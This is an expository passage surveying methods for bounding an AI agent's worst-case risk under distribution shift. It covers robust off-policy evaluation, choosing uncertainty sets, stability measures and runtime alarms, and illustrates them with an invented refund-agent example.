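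A direct method solves the Bellman equation iteratively. The evaluator sets V to 0 everywhere, estimates where the worst tail of next states begins for each state and action, fits Q to the right-hand side, and repeats with the new Q. The error from the arbitrary start shrinks in proportion to γ^M after M rounds. With γ = 0.99, 37% of it remains after 100 rounds, and reducing it to 1% takes about 460. More seriously, any error in the fitted Q directly affects the final risk estimate, and a flexible model such as a neural network may need a lot of data to fit Q accurately.

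Bennett and colleagues therefore add a correction that uses two more estimated functions, the cutoff β at which the worst tail begins and the ratio w of how often the policy visits a state and action in the worst environment to how often they appear in the records. The evaluator begins with the risk that Q predicts from the starting state. For each record, they subtract Q from the observed loss plus the discounted worst-case value of what came next, and multiply the difference by w. They then add the average of these weighted differences to the prediction. If Q is too low in some state, the records from that state raise the estimate, and they raise it more if the policy visits that state often in the worst environment.

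The resulting estimator is *orthogonal*, meaning that small errors in the three functions have no first-order effect on the estimate. The remaining error is the product of the errors in w and Q, plus the squares of the errors in Q and β. Errors of 10% in each would leave roughly 1%, depending on constants. The risk estimate's error is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ as long as the errors in these functions shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, and no estimator of the usual kind has a smaller variance in large samples. Its sampling error is approximately normal, so adding 1.64 standard errors to the estimate gives a 95% upper confidence bound on the worst-case risk. The proof assumes that the recorded transitions are independent, but consecutive steps of one claim are dependent.

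Unlike in ordinary doubly robust estimation, the squared error in Q remains even with a perfect w, because Q also determines which next states count as the worst.

If Q is right, a wrong cutoff only loosens the bound, as a poor choice of b did for single decisions. The estimate still converges to a risk at or above the true worst case, whatever w is. The bound also stays valid if Q solves the Bellman equation with the wrong cutoff. But neither result covers arbitrary errors in Q, such as those from a network that never learned about a rare state, and an operator should expect errors of that kind more than the others.

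### How the estimates performed

Bennett and colleagues tested the method on a small simulated control task. The state is a number between 0 and 5 that tends to drift upwards, and the loss grows with its square. The policy can push the number down for a small penalty, and does so whenever it reaches 2. Lower states are always better, so they could work out the adversary's best choice exactly and compute the true worst case. They drew 20,000 transitions from a slightly different policy, used half to fit the auxiliary functions and half for the final estimate, and did this ten times. The table gives the typical errors on a scale from 0 to 1, calculated as the square roots of the mean squared errors they report.

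| Λ | Q alone | w alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015 | 0.052 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.064 | 0.060 | 0.057 |
| 4 | 0.099 | 0.118 | 0.093 |
| 8 | 0.079 | 0.229 | 0.076 |

The combined estimator did best throughout, but its advantage was large only in the first row, where nothing shifts. With an actual shift, it beat the direct method by about 4% to 11%, a small margin given the variation between the ten runs. Errors of 0.06 to 0.09 would also be large for a retailer whose limit is 0.10, though they were mostly in the safe direction, since all the estimators gave valid bounds in this experiment. The researchers fitted everything five times per dataset and kept the 80th percentile of the value estimates, to offset the method's tendency to underestimate value. In terms of losses, this means keeping one of the lower estimates of risk, which an operator who needs a safe bound might not want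 to do.

The researchers also tried a simulator of sepsis treatment built from hospital records, with 46 measurements per patient and 24 possible treatments. The loss was 1 for a death, 0 for a recovery and 0.5 while treatment continued. With no shift, the combined estimate was 0.468, which matched the true risk, while the direct method gave 0.454. The combined estimate rose to 0.485 with Λ = 2 and 0.662 with Λ = 4, which would mean a very high death rate. The true worst cases are unknown, and the researchers say it is unclear whether a shift of Λ = 4 is realistic. Five runs of the same calculation on the same data varied by about ±0.09 at Λ = 4. The estimates from w alone fell from 0.614 to 0.466 as Λ went from 1 to 2. A true worst case cannot fall as Λ grows, because the larger set contains every environment in the smaller one.

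### Separate choices and lasting causes

The evaluator can use the Bellman equation to find the worst case one state at a time only if the adversary chooses separately for each state and action, an assumption called *rectangularity*. But real changes often link states. Suppose half the steps in a parcel claim deal with the courier and half with the customer, and that a busy season doubles failures in one half while halving them in the other. The risk per claim would rise from 9.5% to about 12%. With Λ = 2, an adversary that chooses separately doubles the failures in both halves, which raises the risk to 18%. That bound is still valid, but it's higher than necessary because failures can't double in both halves at once.

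Causes that last for many steps pose a worse problem, because they can make the bound too low. Suppose the agent ruins a claim if three tracking searches in a row fail, and 10% of searches fail at random. The risk is 0.1³, or 0.1%. Later the random failures stop, but the courier's system is down all day on one day in ten. The overall failure rate is still 10%, but the risk is now 10% too. An evaluator who applied Λ = 2 to the overall failure rate would have computed a worst case of only 0.2³, or 0.8%. If the state had included the number of failed searches so far, the change would be obvious, because the chance of another failure after the first rose from 10% to 100%. The change would still lie outside the set, though, because no Λ allows the chance of success to fall to zero.

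Hidden causes also distort records collected under other policies. Suppose experienced staff used to handle the claims and could sense which customers were honest, but nobody logged it. Half the customers were honest. At each of ten steps, staff believed an honest customer's account with probability 60% and a dishonest one's with probability 40%. The retailer wants to evaluate a policy that always believes the customer, so it looks at the claims in which staff did so all ten times. Honest customers outnumber dishonest ones in those claims by about 58 to 1 (1.5^10), so they make up 98% of the customers there, but only half of those the new policy would face. If each step had involved a different, randomly chosen customer, the honest share among believed accounts would have been 60% at every step.

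Bennett and colleagues assume that hidden causes are drawn afresh at every step, and say that all the closely related work does too. They cite a 2020 result by Hongseok Namkoong and co-workers, which shows that hidden causes that depend on their earlier values can change a policy's value by an amount that grows exponentially with the number of steps. A per-step Λ does not protect against this.

The best remedy is to record the cause and make it part of the state. *Adaptive Estimation and Optimal Control in Offline Contextual MDPs without Stationarity* (Bhattacharyya, Chakrabarty and Banerjee, 2026) estimates transition rules when a recorded context, such as a patient's changing health, evolves over time and affects both the transitions and the costs. The main guarantee doesn't require the process to settle into a stable pattern, but the current state, action and context must together determine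 the probabilities of the next state, so it covers only recorded causes. The method aims to estimate the transition rule and find low-cost actions, so an operator would still need to add a worst-case calculation.

### Next states that nobody recorded

A limit Λ, like the density-ratio and KL limits for single decisions, leaves out outcomes that never occurred in the reference environment. *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gao and Zha, 2020) uses the Wasserstein distance instead. For each state, the adversary can move probability from the recorded pairs of action and next state to other pairs, as long as the average distance moved stays within a chosen radius. A parcel that always took three days in the records could take four in the worst case. The theory covers only finitely many states and actions.

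They also address the *curse of horizon*. In the blurred-photograph example, each request for a clearer picture had an importance weight of 3. If an episode contains ten such requests, the weights multiply to 3^10, or about 59,000, and one episode can dominate the estimate. The variance grows exponentially with the length of the task. The remedy is to weight each state by how often the new policy visits it compared with the old one, instead of weighting whole episodes. (The ratio w above does the same job for the worst environment.)

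With a suitable radius, the policy's worst and best values over the uncertainty set form a confidence interval for its value in an unchanged environment, and similar guarantees hold for an environment that has shifted. The records can come from a single long run and don't have to be independent transitions, which suits real logs better. But the overlap condition now covers states as well as actions.

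### Shifting one component at a time

Wibowo and colleagues divide a reinforcement-learning task into five components that can shift separately. For the parcel claims, these are the situations in which claims begin, what the agent observes of them, how the software turns the trained policy into actions, the transition rule, and the rule for scoring results. The third component covers changes such as running the model at lower numerical precision. Strictly speaking, such a change alters the policy, so a bound computed for the old version no longer applies.

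The basic model of Bennett and colleagues lets only the transition rule shift and keeps the starting situations and the scoring rule fixed, so a shorter return window again falls outside it. An evaluator could partly include changes in observation by defining the state as whatever the agent observes, but the current observation may then not contain everything that determines the next one.

A shift in observations can lower a policy's score more than a shift in the transition rule. Wibowo and colleagues compiled tests from an existing benchmark, Robust Gymnasium, in which a simulated running robot learned without noise and testers then added random noise while keeping its policy fixed. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 lowered the score by 84% when added to the observations and by 34% when added to the actions, which in effect changes the transition rule. Equal noise doesn't mean an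 equally large shift in the two components, so the tests don't show that observation shifts are worse in general. But they do show that the size of a disturbance means little unless we know which component it applies to.

The ranking of methods can also reverse depending on the kind of change. In tests of simulated robot hands, a training method called PIE-G succeeded 60% of the time after large changes of colour but only 16% after large changes of camera view. Another method, SGQN, succeeded 32% of the time after the colour changes and 51% after the camera changes. Both had succeeded on nearly 90% of attempts in training, according to values read off published curves.

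Wibowo and colleagues also ran their own experiments on a 30 × 30 grid, where an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles. They changed one component after 250 episodes and let the agent keep learning for another 150, with five runs for each condition. When the obstacles started to move, the average success rate fell from 96% to 80% for DQN and from 73% to 46% for PPO, both standard learning methods. When the agent's view shifted by one cell, DQN's rate fell to 44%, while PPO's rose slightly to 76%. Because the agents kept learning, these figures combine the harm done by the shift with the recovery from it, so they are weak evidence of how a deployed policy that stays fixed would perform.

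The reported success rate is an average over the last 50 episodes, so a single episode can change it by at most two percentage points. The immediate effect of the change of view therefore looks small, even though DQN's success rate later fell as low as 17%. An operator watching the same average would see almost nothing at first.

Two shifts can even hide each other. In an example from the same paper, an agent starts on the left side of a room 70% of the time. Then that share drops to 30%, and its camera starts to mirror the image at the same time. The agent still observes "left" 70% of the time, so a monitor that compares first observations finds no change. A monitor can only detect the shift once the agent moves, because what the agent sees no longer matches the direction it moved.

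## How large a shift should the bound allow for?

Every worst-case figure so far has depended on a limit that somebody chose. For a refund agent with an average risk of 2%, a KL limit of 0.13 gives a worst-case risk of about 12.5%, and a limit of 2.25 gives about 72%. (As before, the figures for the agent are invented. The two limits are divergences that researchers measured within their own training data, in a study described below.)

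The retailer can't work out the right limit from the 10,000 reviewed decisions, because they all come from one environment. If they all came from the same spring, they would look the same whether the next Christmas doubled the share of unwanted gifts or multiplied it by ten. Namkoong and colleagues call choosing the size of the shift in a principled way a long-standing open problem, and Wang and colleagues, whose method covers only changes in outcomes, take the limit as given. The choice has to rest on other information, such as expert judgement or records of other environments. Alternatively, the operator can start from the risk they will accept and work backwards to a limit.

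### Asking experts what may change

In *Towards Robust Off-Policy Evaluation via Human Inputs*, Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2022) ask a domain expert to name the features that may shift. Their method, Robust OPE, caps the density ratio of those features and assumes that everything else depends on them as before. A manager at the retailer might say that only the share of requests without an order number will change. With a cap of five, the worst-case risk is then 6% instead of 10%, as calculated earlier.

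There is some evidence that real shifts are partial in this way. Singh and colleagues compared 10 US states in census data, the periods before and after 2006 in loan data, and 11 hospitals in medical data. Only 4 of the 28 loan features changed between the two periods, and only a few pairs of states differed in every census feature. The statistical tests behind these counts can miss small shifts when data are scarce, so the true numbers may be higher.

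In one experiment, researchers evaluated a policy for dosing warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, using records of 5,528 patients whose correct dose was known. The policy did worse for patients whose race was recorded as unknown, and the researchers raised that group's share by removing other patients. Robust OPE, set to allow for a shift in race, estimated the policy's accuracy better than a method that corrected only for the change of policy. A joint method that let everything shift had a mean squared error of about 0.7, or a typical error of 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1. The cap in this test appears to have been 1.25, which can raise an error rate by at most a quarter. The joint method's large error therefore probably came partly from how it handled the importance weights, and not only from the width of its uncertainty set.

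They also tried two simulated tasks with many steps. In one, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff. In the other, a policy treats sepsis patients and receives a reward of 1 for a discharge and −1 for a death. For the sepsis task, Robust OPE let only the patients' glucose levels behave differently. The table gives the average estimated values, where higher is better.

| Task and cap at each step | No shift | Everything may shift | Only named features may shift |
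|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 1.25 | −1,136 | −1,222 | −1,191 |
| Grid, 2.5 | −1,136 | −1,448 | −1,416 |
| Sepsis, 1.25 | −0.04 | −0.94 | −0.66 |

On the grid, naming the features removed about 37% of the fall in value with the smaller cap, but only 10% with the larger one. In the sepsis task, it removed about 31%. The researchers did not compare the bounds with the policies' actual values in shifted environments, so the table shows that the bounds became less pessimistic but not whether they became more accurate.

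The expert still has to choose the cap. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that experts can more easily say which features will change than by how much. In a test on artificial data, ignoring the shift worked best when the shift was small, Robust OPE when it was moderate, and the joint method when it was large. So an expert who names the right feature can still get a bound that is too optimistic.

### Testing past environments

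If the retailer has already run the agent in several countries, it can compare them to see what differed. Avery, Pendse and Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainty Sets for Distributionally Robust Bandits Using Structural Equation Models*, turn such comparisons into an uncertainty set. They start from a causal graph, a diagram of which variables directly affect which others. For each variable, they test whether its distribution still differs between environments (here, countries) once its direct causes are known. Suppose customers in one country attach more photographs, but only because they buy more phones. For any given type of product, the share of requests with photographs is the same in every country, so only the mix of products has shifted.

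For each shifted variable, the method fits an equation in every past environment. The equation adds up a constant, some noise and the effects of the variable's causes. If a missing order number raised the error rate by 8 percentage points in one country and by 12 in another, the uncertainty set would contain every effect from 8 to 12 points. An optimisation program then finds the combination of values that gives the worst average result, assuming that every variable can take its worst value at the same time.

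Avery and colleagues compared this with KL sets, using artificial data and a voter-turnout trial in several Michigan cities. The largest KL divergence between parts of the training data was 2.25 in the artificial data and 0.13 in the trial. On the artificial data, the method based on causal equations came very close to the true worst case. The joint KL method gave an average return of −86 and the factored one −35. Returns ran from 0 to 1, and reweighting them can't produce a negative average, so these figures must be partly due to problems with the calculation. On the voting data, where shifts were smaller, the KL estimates were 0.10 and 0.17, and the causal method again came closer to the worst case.

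The artificial test favoured the causal method because the data followed additive equations of the kind it fits, and every shift in the test environments was no larger than one in the training environments. A retailer can't count on the next change staying within the range of earlier ones. When the researchers deliberately gave their method a wrong causal graph, it still came second on the artificial data, but they regard a badly specified model as its main limitation. The method also needs named variables with measurable effects, which are hard to define for a customer's letter.

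### Measuring natural shifts

A simpler approach is to measure how far past environments differed and use the largest difference as the limit. Suppose the retailer has measured 12 quarter-to-quarter shifts. If the next shift comes from the same process as the earlier ones, it has a 1 in 13 chance of exceeding all of them. To reduce that chance to 1%, the retailer would need 99 past shifts, or about 25 years of records. Using records from several shops would help, as long as the shops don't all change for the same reason.

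The operator also needs to know what kind of shift to expect. In *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) examined 172 pairs of environments from eight tabular datasets. The most common shifts changed the relation between inputs and outcomes, although most machine learning research has focused on changes in the inputs. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) offers an explanation. People label images consistently, so in computer vision mostly the images change. Tables often leave out variables that affect the outcome, and when those variables change, the same recorded inputs lead to different outcomes. A refund agent's records probably have the same gap, because they omit much of what makes a claim valid.

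An operator can see new inputs at once but may wait weeks for outcomes, so it would be useful to predict shifts in outcomes from shifts in inputs. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, looked for such a link in 680 studies from two projects that repeated social-science experiments, covering 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. For each pair of sites, they used the results at one to construct a range that should contain the result at the other 95% of the time. Ranges that corrected for participants' age, gender, education and similar characteristics contained the result less than 95% of the time, and sometimes did worse than ranges that assumed no shift.

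The changes in inputs therefore didn't explain the differences between sites, but they did indicate how large those differences were. Jin and colleagues measured the shift in inputs as the typical change in a characteristic's average, in standard deviations. They measured the unexplained shift as the change in the average result that the inputs don't explain, divided by the standard deviation of the unexplained part of individual results. On these scales, the unexplained shift was usually no larger than the shift in inputs.

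For the refund agent, suppose the share of requests without an order number rises from 10% to 16%. This yes-or-no feature has a standard deviation of 0.3, so the shift is 0.06/0.3 = 0.2 standard deviations. With error rates of 11% without an order number and 1% with one, the new mix raises the agent's risk from 2% to 2.6%. The unexplained part of the loss has a standard deviation of about 0.137, so an unexplained shift of 0.2 would add another 2.7 percentage points, bringing the risk to about 5.3%, well within the retailer's 10% limit.

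This example also shows that Jin and colleagues' finding can fit with the findings on tabular data, because two shifts of the same standardised size can have very different effects on risk. Here the unexplained shift does more than four times as much harm as the other, because an order number is a weak predictor of whether a particular decision will be wrong.

Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which many small, independent accidents make some kinds of people slightly more common at a site and others slightly rarer. Such accidents affect recorded and unrecorded characteristics alike, so the shift in the recorded ones gives an idea of the shift in the unrecorded ones. They limit their claim to settings like these projects, in which every site tried to follow the same procedure. A deliberate change breaks the pattern: when the retailer shortens its return window, the inputs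 don't shift, so this method would predict no change in outcomes.

Measuring past shifts is also hard when the environments contain different kinds of cases. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of a change in the input-outcome relation is not well defined then. If one shop sells concert tickets and the other doesn't, the second shop has no ticket refund decisions to compare. The paper proposes a measure that avoids this problem, with estimators whose error shrinks predictably as the data grow, but the measure can't supply the missing outcomes.

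### Starting from the acceptable risk

Instead of choosing a shift and computing the risk, the operator can choose the highest acceptable risk and compute the shift that would reach it. Namkoong and colleagues call the result the *stability* of a system. For a limit y and reference environment P, stability is the smallest KL divergence at which some changed environment Q has a risk of at least y:

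$$I(y) = \min_Q \{ D(Q \| P) : E_Q[L] \ge y \}.$$

Any smaller shift keeps the risk below y, so this number is also the tolerated shift. This approach is useful because a manager can usually say how many wrong refunds the business can afford, but hardly anyone can say how much KL divergence to allow for. Namkoong and colleagues compare the approach to the reasoning that made the link between smoking and lung cancer credible. An unrecorded factor, such as a hormone, could have explained the link only if its effect had been unrealistically large.

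The formula for computing stability follows from the KL bound for single decisions, which says that the risk in a changed environment is at most $a \log E[e^{L/a}] + aD$. Writing λ for 1/a and rearranging shows that an environment whose risk reaches y must have a divergence of at least $\lambda y - \log E[e^{\lambda L}]$. This holds for every positive λ, and the highest of these values is the stability:

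$$I(y) = \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \{ \lambda y - \log E[e^{\lambda L}] \}.$$

To estimate it, Namkoong and colleagues replace the expectation with an average over the recorded losses and search numerically for the best λ.

For the refund agent, with the upper confidence bound of 3.4% as the reference risk and 10% as the limit, the best λ is about 1.16. Then λy is 0.116 and the logarithm is 0.071, so the tolerated shift is the difference, about 0.045. In the environment that reaches the limit, wrong decisions are about three times as common as in the reference environment, and right ones are about 7% less common. If the retailer caps the density ratio instead, the tolerated ratio is 10/3.4, or about 3.

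| Decisions reviewed (2% wrong) | Upper bound on risk | Tolerated density ratio | Tolerated KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8.1% | 1.2 | 0.002 |
| 10,000 | 3.4% | 3.0 | 0.045 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.1% | 4.7 | 0.079 |

With only 500 reviewed decisions, sampling error leaves almost no room for a shift. Reviewing more decisions raises the tolerated ratio, but never above 5, because the agent's true error rate is 2%.

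Stability gets harder to estimate as the limit moves further above the average loss, because the estimate then depends on the rarest cases with the highest losses. Namkoong and colleagues prove this for losses with no maximum, such as waiting times, when the chance of a loss above t falls roughly as $e^{-\sigma t}$. The error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for moderate limits, but only as $n^{-\alpha/(\sigma y)}$ for higher ones, where y is the limit, n is the number of samples and α describes the shape of the tail. With α = 0.75 and y = 3/σ, which is at least three times the average loss, the exponent is −1/4, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data instead of four times. They also prove that no estimator can improve on these rates by more than logarithmic factors.

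The refund agent's losses can't exceed 1, so that theorem doesn't apply to it, but a simpler version of the problem still affects it. If staff had reviewed 300 decisions and found no errors, no reweighting of those decisions could produce a risk of 10%, so the estimated stability would be infinite. A 95% confidence bound on the risk would be about 1%, which gives a tolerated ratio of about 10. The operator should therefore start from the confidence bound, as in the table, rather than the raw average.

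Namkoong and colleagues tested whether stability identifies fragile systems. In a simulated queue with three types of job, a policy trained by reinforcement learning had an average cost of 1,869, slightly lower than the 1,904 of a simple priority rule. With the cost limit set at about twice that level, the simple rule was slightly more stable, at 0.236 against 0.225, and the gap grew with higher limits. The simple rule also held up better under simulated changes such as a sudden surge in arrivals.

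They also applied it to the healthcare predictions from 2015, allowing only a set of core variables to shift. The model with the lowest test error, 14.9%, had a stability of 0.64. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, had 0.71, and logistic regression had 0.97. On data from later years, the first model became much less accurate, mainly because it relied too heavily on the number of home visits by health workers, which changed over time. The other two did about equally well, so the measure identified the fragile model but exaggerated the difference between the others.

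### Can a bound be too cautious?

The tolerated shift still depends on the shape of the uncertainty set. If only the share of requests without an order number can change, then, ignoring sampling error, the agent's risk reaches 10% when that share rises from 10% to 90%, a density ratio of nine. If everything can change, the tolerated ratio is five. The corresponding KL divergences are about 1.76 and 0.084, so the narrower set allows a divergence about twenty times as large.

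Critics say that wide sets lead to the rejection of systems that would work well. If one town's share of orders grows from 5% to 25%, the KL divergence is about 0.23, five times the 0.045 the retailer can tolerate. But the agent may handle that town's requests as well as any others. Records contain many features that change for harmless reasons, and a bound that covers all of them soon rules out nothing. Jin and colleagues saw a similar effect in the replication projects. Worst-case ranges contained the actual results as often as they should, but were too wide to be of much use, even though the researchers had set the size of the shift using data an analyst wouldn't normally have.

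Avery and colleagues add that wide sets can include absurd environments, such as ones with people of negative age. This can happen with the Wasserstein distance but not with density-ratio or KL sets. In those sets, the absurd environments are usually improbable combinations of circumstances, such as a month in which only the hardest requests arrive.

A narrow set, however, gives no protection against changes its designer left out. A bound that lets only the mix of requests change would still give the refund agent a clean result after the retailer shortened its return window. Singh and colleagues warn against relying on robust estimates without examining the assumptions behind them, and note that an adversary could manipulate the environment to make the estimates wrong. A fraudster, for example, would look for changes that the experts thought implausible.

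One reply is to treat different kinds of change differently, as Wang and colleagues do when they keep the worst-case assumption only for outcomes. The retailer also knows its own decisions in advance, so a new return window doesn't need an uncertainty set. Staff can retest the agent under the new rule before it takes effect.

The dispute over how large a shift to allow for matters here because, when an operator wants to know the worst-case risk of a fixed policy, the uncertainty set directly determines the answer. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* found that models trained to be robust did no better than ordinary ones, and that the choice of model type mattered more than the uncertainty set or its size, but its comparison concerns training rather than the evaluation of a fixed policy.

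The operator can compute both bounds to see whether the choice matters. If the agent stays within the limit even when everything may change, the operator doesn't need to decide which changes are plausible. If it exceeds the limit when only the mix may change, it will also exceed it under any wider set of changes. With a cap of five, the refund agent falls between these cases, because its worst-case risk is 6% if only the mix changes and about 17%, including sampling error, if everything may change. Whether the retailer should accept the agent depends on whether error rates within each kind of request will stay roughly the same, which staff can test by regularly rechecking a few decisions of each kind.

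## How can a bound be turned into an alarm?

A worst-case bound computed before launch stays the same however the agent performs afterwards. To turn it into an alarm, the operator has to compare it with something measured while the system runs. There are three ways to do this, and the names below are not standard terms.

| Alarm | What the operator needs | Rule | What an alarm means |
|---|---|---|---|
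| Margin alarm | Recent logs, an uncertainty set and a risk limit | Recompute the worst-case risk from the recent logs and flag it if it exceeds the limit | A further shift of the allowed size could push the risk over the limit |
| Shift alarm | Reference data, recent cases and the tolerated shift | Measure the shift from the reference data and flag it if it exceeds the tolerated shift | The bound no longer rules out a risk above the limit |
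| Loss alarm | Recent cases with known outcomes and a bound on the risk | Flag it if the live losses are too high to fit the bound | The risk is higher than the bound allows |

Researchers have built several loss alarms. A short literature search found no complete working version of a margin alarm or a shift alarm, although some systems come close to one or the other.

### Warning before anything fails

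The margin alarm and the shift alarm are attractive because they could go off before any refund has gone wrong. Suppose that only the mix of requests can change. In our invented example, the refund agent still mishandles 11% of requests without an order number and 1% of the others. With a density ratio of at most five, requests without an order number could grow from 10% to 50% of the traffic, which would make the worst-case risk 6%.

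Now suppose their share rises to 18%. The agent's actual risk is only about 2.8%, but another fivefold increase would take the share to 90% and the risk to 10%. Any further rise therefore sets off the margin alarm, even though staff haven't reviewed any new decisions. A shift alarm with the same uncertainty set would not go off until the share reached 90%, because the tolerated shift is a ninefold increase. The margin alarm goes off at a 1.8-fold increase because it leaves room for another fivefold increase, and 1.8 × 5 = 9.

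Recomputing the bound is much less useful if everything may change. With right-or-wrong losses, the worst-case risk is then five times the recent error rate, so a margin alarm set at 10% is the same as a loss alarm set at 2%. The margin alarm can't go off before errors occur. It would also go off on launch day, because the agent's worst-case risk, including sampling error, was already 17%.

Tasks with many steps can give earlier warning, because an agent can start reaching riskier situations before its results get worse. If couriers begin to deny that they ever had a parcel, the claims agent will spend more time in states with a high worst-case loss, even while most claims still end well. An operator could watch for this by rerunning the estimator of Bennett and colleagues on each month's transitions. They did not attach an alarm to it, and noise like that in their sepsis estimates would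 make it hard for a retailer to apply a limit of 10%.

The retailer could set a shift alarm at the tolerated KL divergence of 0.045, which assumes that everything may change. Namkoong and colleagues provide the calculation, but they used it to compare system designs, not to monitor a live system. If staff measure only whether each request has an order number, the divergence reaches 0.045 when the share without one rises from 10% to about 20%. If the agent still handles each kind of request as well as before, its risk at that point is 3%. The alarm would be very early, or false if the mix then stopped changing.

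The shift measured on one feature is never larger than the whole shift. This follows from the *data processing inequality*, the standard result that summarizing two sets of data in the same way cannot increase the divergence between them. A measured shift above 0.045 is therefore evidence that the environment has left the range the bound covers, unless sampling error explains it. A smaller measured shift is only weak evidence that the environment is still within that range, because the rest of the change may be in unmeasured features or in the outcomes.

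The size of a shift is also a poor predictor of the harm it does. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) gives an example in which a model predicts people's income from US census data. The average inputs in Washington, DC, and in South Dakota differ from California's by similar amounts. Yet the model's error fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. A shift alarm with a single threshold would have treated the two places alike.

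In the same paper, the monitor uses the measured shift only to decide when to collect many more outcomes, and those outcomes alone can raise the alarm. At the retailer, a jump in requests without order numbers would lead staff to review more decisions, and a manager would hear about it only if the reviews turned out badly. The drawback is that the monitor collected almost every outcome after harmless shifts.

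Measuring the shift is also technically difficult, because some distances between datasets have no known false-alarm rate at a given threshold. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a study of large e-commerce systems, tested the sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares two datasets along many random directions. In one set of tests on strong drift, it caught 82.7% of the shifts but raised false alarms about 10% of the time. In 60 trials without any shift, its false-alarm rate never came near the intended 5%. Random directions can also miss a change that affects only a few of many features, so the measured distance is too small. The study concludes that such a distance can prompt someone to look, but that operational decisions need a test with a controlled false-alarm rate.

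### The nearest working systems

*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) describes the system closest to a margin alarm. Robots must meet a requirement over a whole run, such as keeping a box below a certain speed whenever it is near a person. Each run gets a score that is positive if the robot meets the requirement. Partway through a run, a neural network predicts the remaining movements, and the method subtracts a safety margin from the predicted score. If the result is still positive, the run will succeed with at least a chosen probability, here 80%.

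The margin comes from earlier runs in which the true score is known. Without a shift, it is roughly the 80th percentile of the amounts by which the predictions were too optimistic. To allow for a shift, the method takes a higher percentile. If the shift changes no event's probability by more than ε (a total variation distance of at most ε), adding ε to the percentile is enough. For ε = 0.051, the margin is about the 85th percentile.

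The method only works for shifts smaller than the accepted failure probability. Once ε reaches that probability, which is 20% here, the percentile reaches 100 and the margin becomes infinite. The number of earlier runs needed rises steeply as ε approaches this limit. By the paper's formula, a shift of 0.142 needs at least 17 runs, a shift of 0.19 needs 99 and a shift of 0.199 needs 999. A retailer that accepts a failure rate of only 10% could allow for a total variation distance of less than 0.1.

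In a simple example with a simulated aircraft, Zhao and colleagues made the random noise slightly larger than in the earlier runs. Over 50 repetitions, only the robust version of their main method reached the intended 80%. In another simulation, a robot arm carried a box past a human inspector, and they moved the range of the box's starting positions by one centimetre in each direction. Two more cautious versions of the method kept their guarantee more than 80% of the time.

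An alarm could go off when the score is no longer positive after the subtraction, and this could happen before the robot does anything wrong. However, the margin comes from runs recorded at the design stage, not from recent logs. To set ε, the researchers compared runs from before and after the shift, which an operator can't do in advance. They also report how often the guarantee held, but not how many alarms would have been false or how early they would have come. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) measures timing by counting the steps between an alarm and the violation that follows. Its method gives a slightly weaker guarantee in exchange for working under any shift, so it doesn't use an uncertainty set.

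The methods most similar to the shift alarm come from software verification, where engineers prove that a system is safe as long as its environment meets certain assumptions. In a small example from *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016), designers verify a system on the assumption that a property of its environment stays below 0.2, while the true upper limit is 0.15. If the true limit later rises to 0.25, a monitor detects that the assumption has failed and puts the system into a safe state. The 0.2 threshold serves as a tolerated shift, although it limits a single quantity rather than a whole distribution.

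Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, developed a method for neural network controllers whose safety proofs rest on assumptions that can't be observed directly. For each assumption, a monitor estimates the probability that it still holds, and the method combines these estimates into one level of confidence that the proof applies. They tested it on a simulated car that has to climb a hill within 110 steps and on a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. The car sometimes faced a steeper hill than the proof assumed, and the underwater vehicle's fin sometimes got stuck.

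Broken assumptions were a strong sign of trouble in these tests. When the assumptions failed, the car succeeded only 18% of the time and the underwater vehicle stayed safe only 6% of the time. This differs from the census example partly by design, because the method calls for assumptions whose failure usually leads to an accident. The combined monitor, which multiplies the two estimates, also did better than either monitor alone. Monitors can be compared by the chance that a monitor's confidence is higher at a random moment that turns out safe than at one that turns out unsafe, where guessing would give 0.5. The combined monitor scored 0.78 for the car, compared with 0.70 and 0.67 for the separate monitors, and 0.82 for the underwater vehicle, compared with 0.80 and 0.66.

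Ruchkin and colleagues estimate whether each assumption holds, but their method is not a full shift alarm because it doesn't measure how far the environment has moved and compare that with the distance the system can tolerate. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) supplies some of the missing measurement. Its monitor uses images from a taxiing aircraft to distinguish a degraded camera from an unfamiliar airport. In 100 trials of each shift, it always identified the right cause and raised no false alarms, but it does not estimate how much either shift would harm the aircraft's performance.

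Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* that a program often receives its inputs through a software library that changes their format. A monitor that reads the inputs in a different form may raise alarms that don't correspond to any broken assumption, so the monitor needs checking too. The retailer could have the opposite problem. A monitor that examines the original photographs would miss the damage the new upload form does, because the agent sees only the compressed versions.

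### What the losses can prove

A loss alarm needs outcomes, which may arrive late or not at all, but it doesn't require anyone to judge whether a shift is harmful. Suppose staff review 500 of the refund agent's live decisions and find 60 wrong, an error rate of 12%. Hoeffding's inequality, which gave an upper bound for the reference data, also gives a lower bound for the live data. At 97.5% confidence, the live risk is at least 12% minus $\sqrt{\ln(1/0.025)/(2 \times 500)}$ (6.1 percentage points), or about 5.9%.

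The reference risk was at most 3.4%, also at 97.5% confidence. Both bounds hold together with at least 95% confidence, so at that level the agent's risk has risen by at least 2.5 percentage points. These bounds are valid for a single planned check, and weekly checks require different ones.

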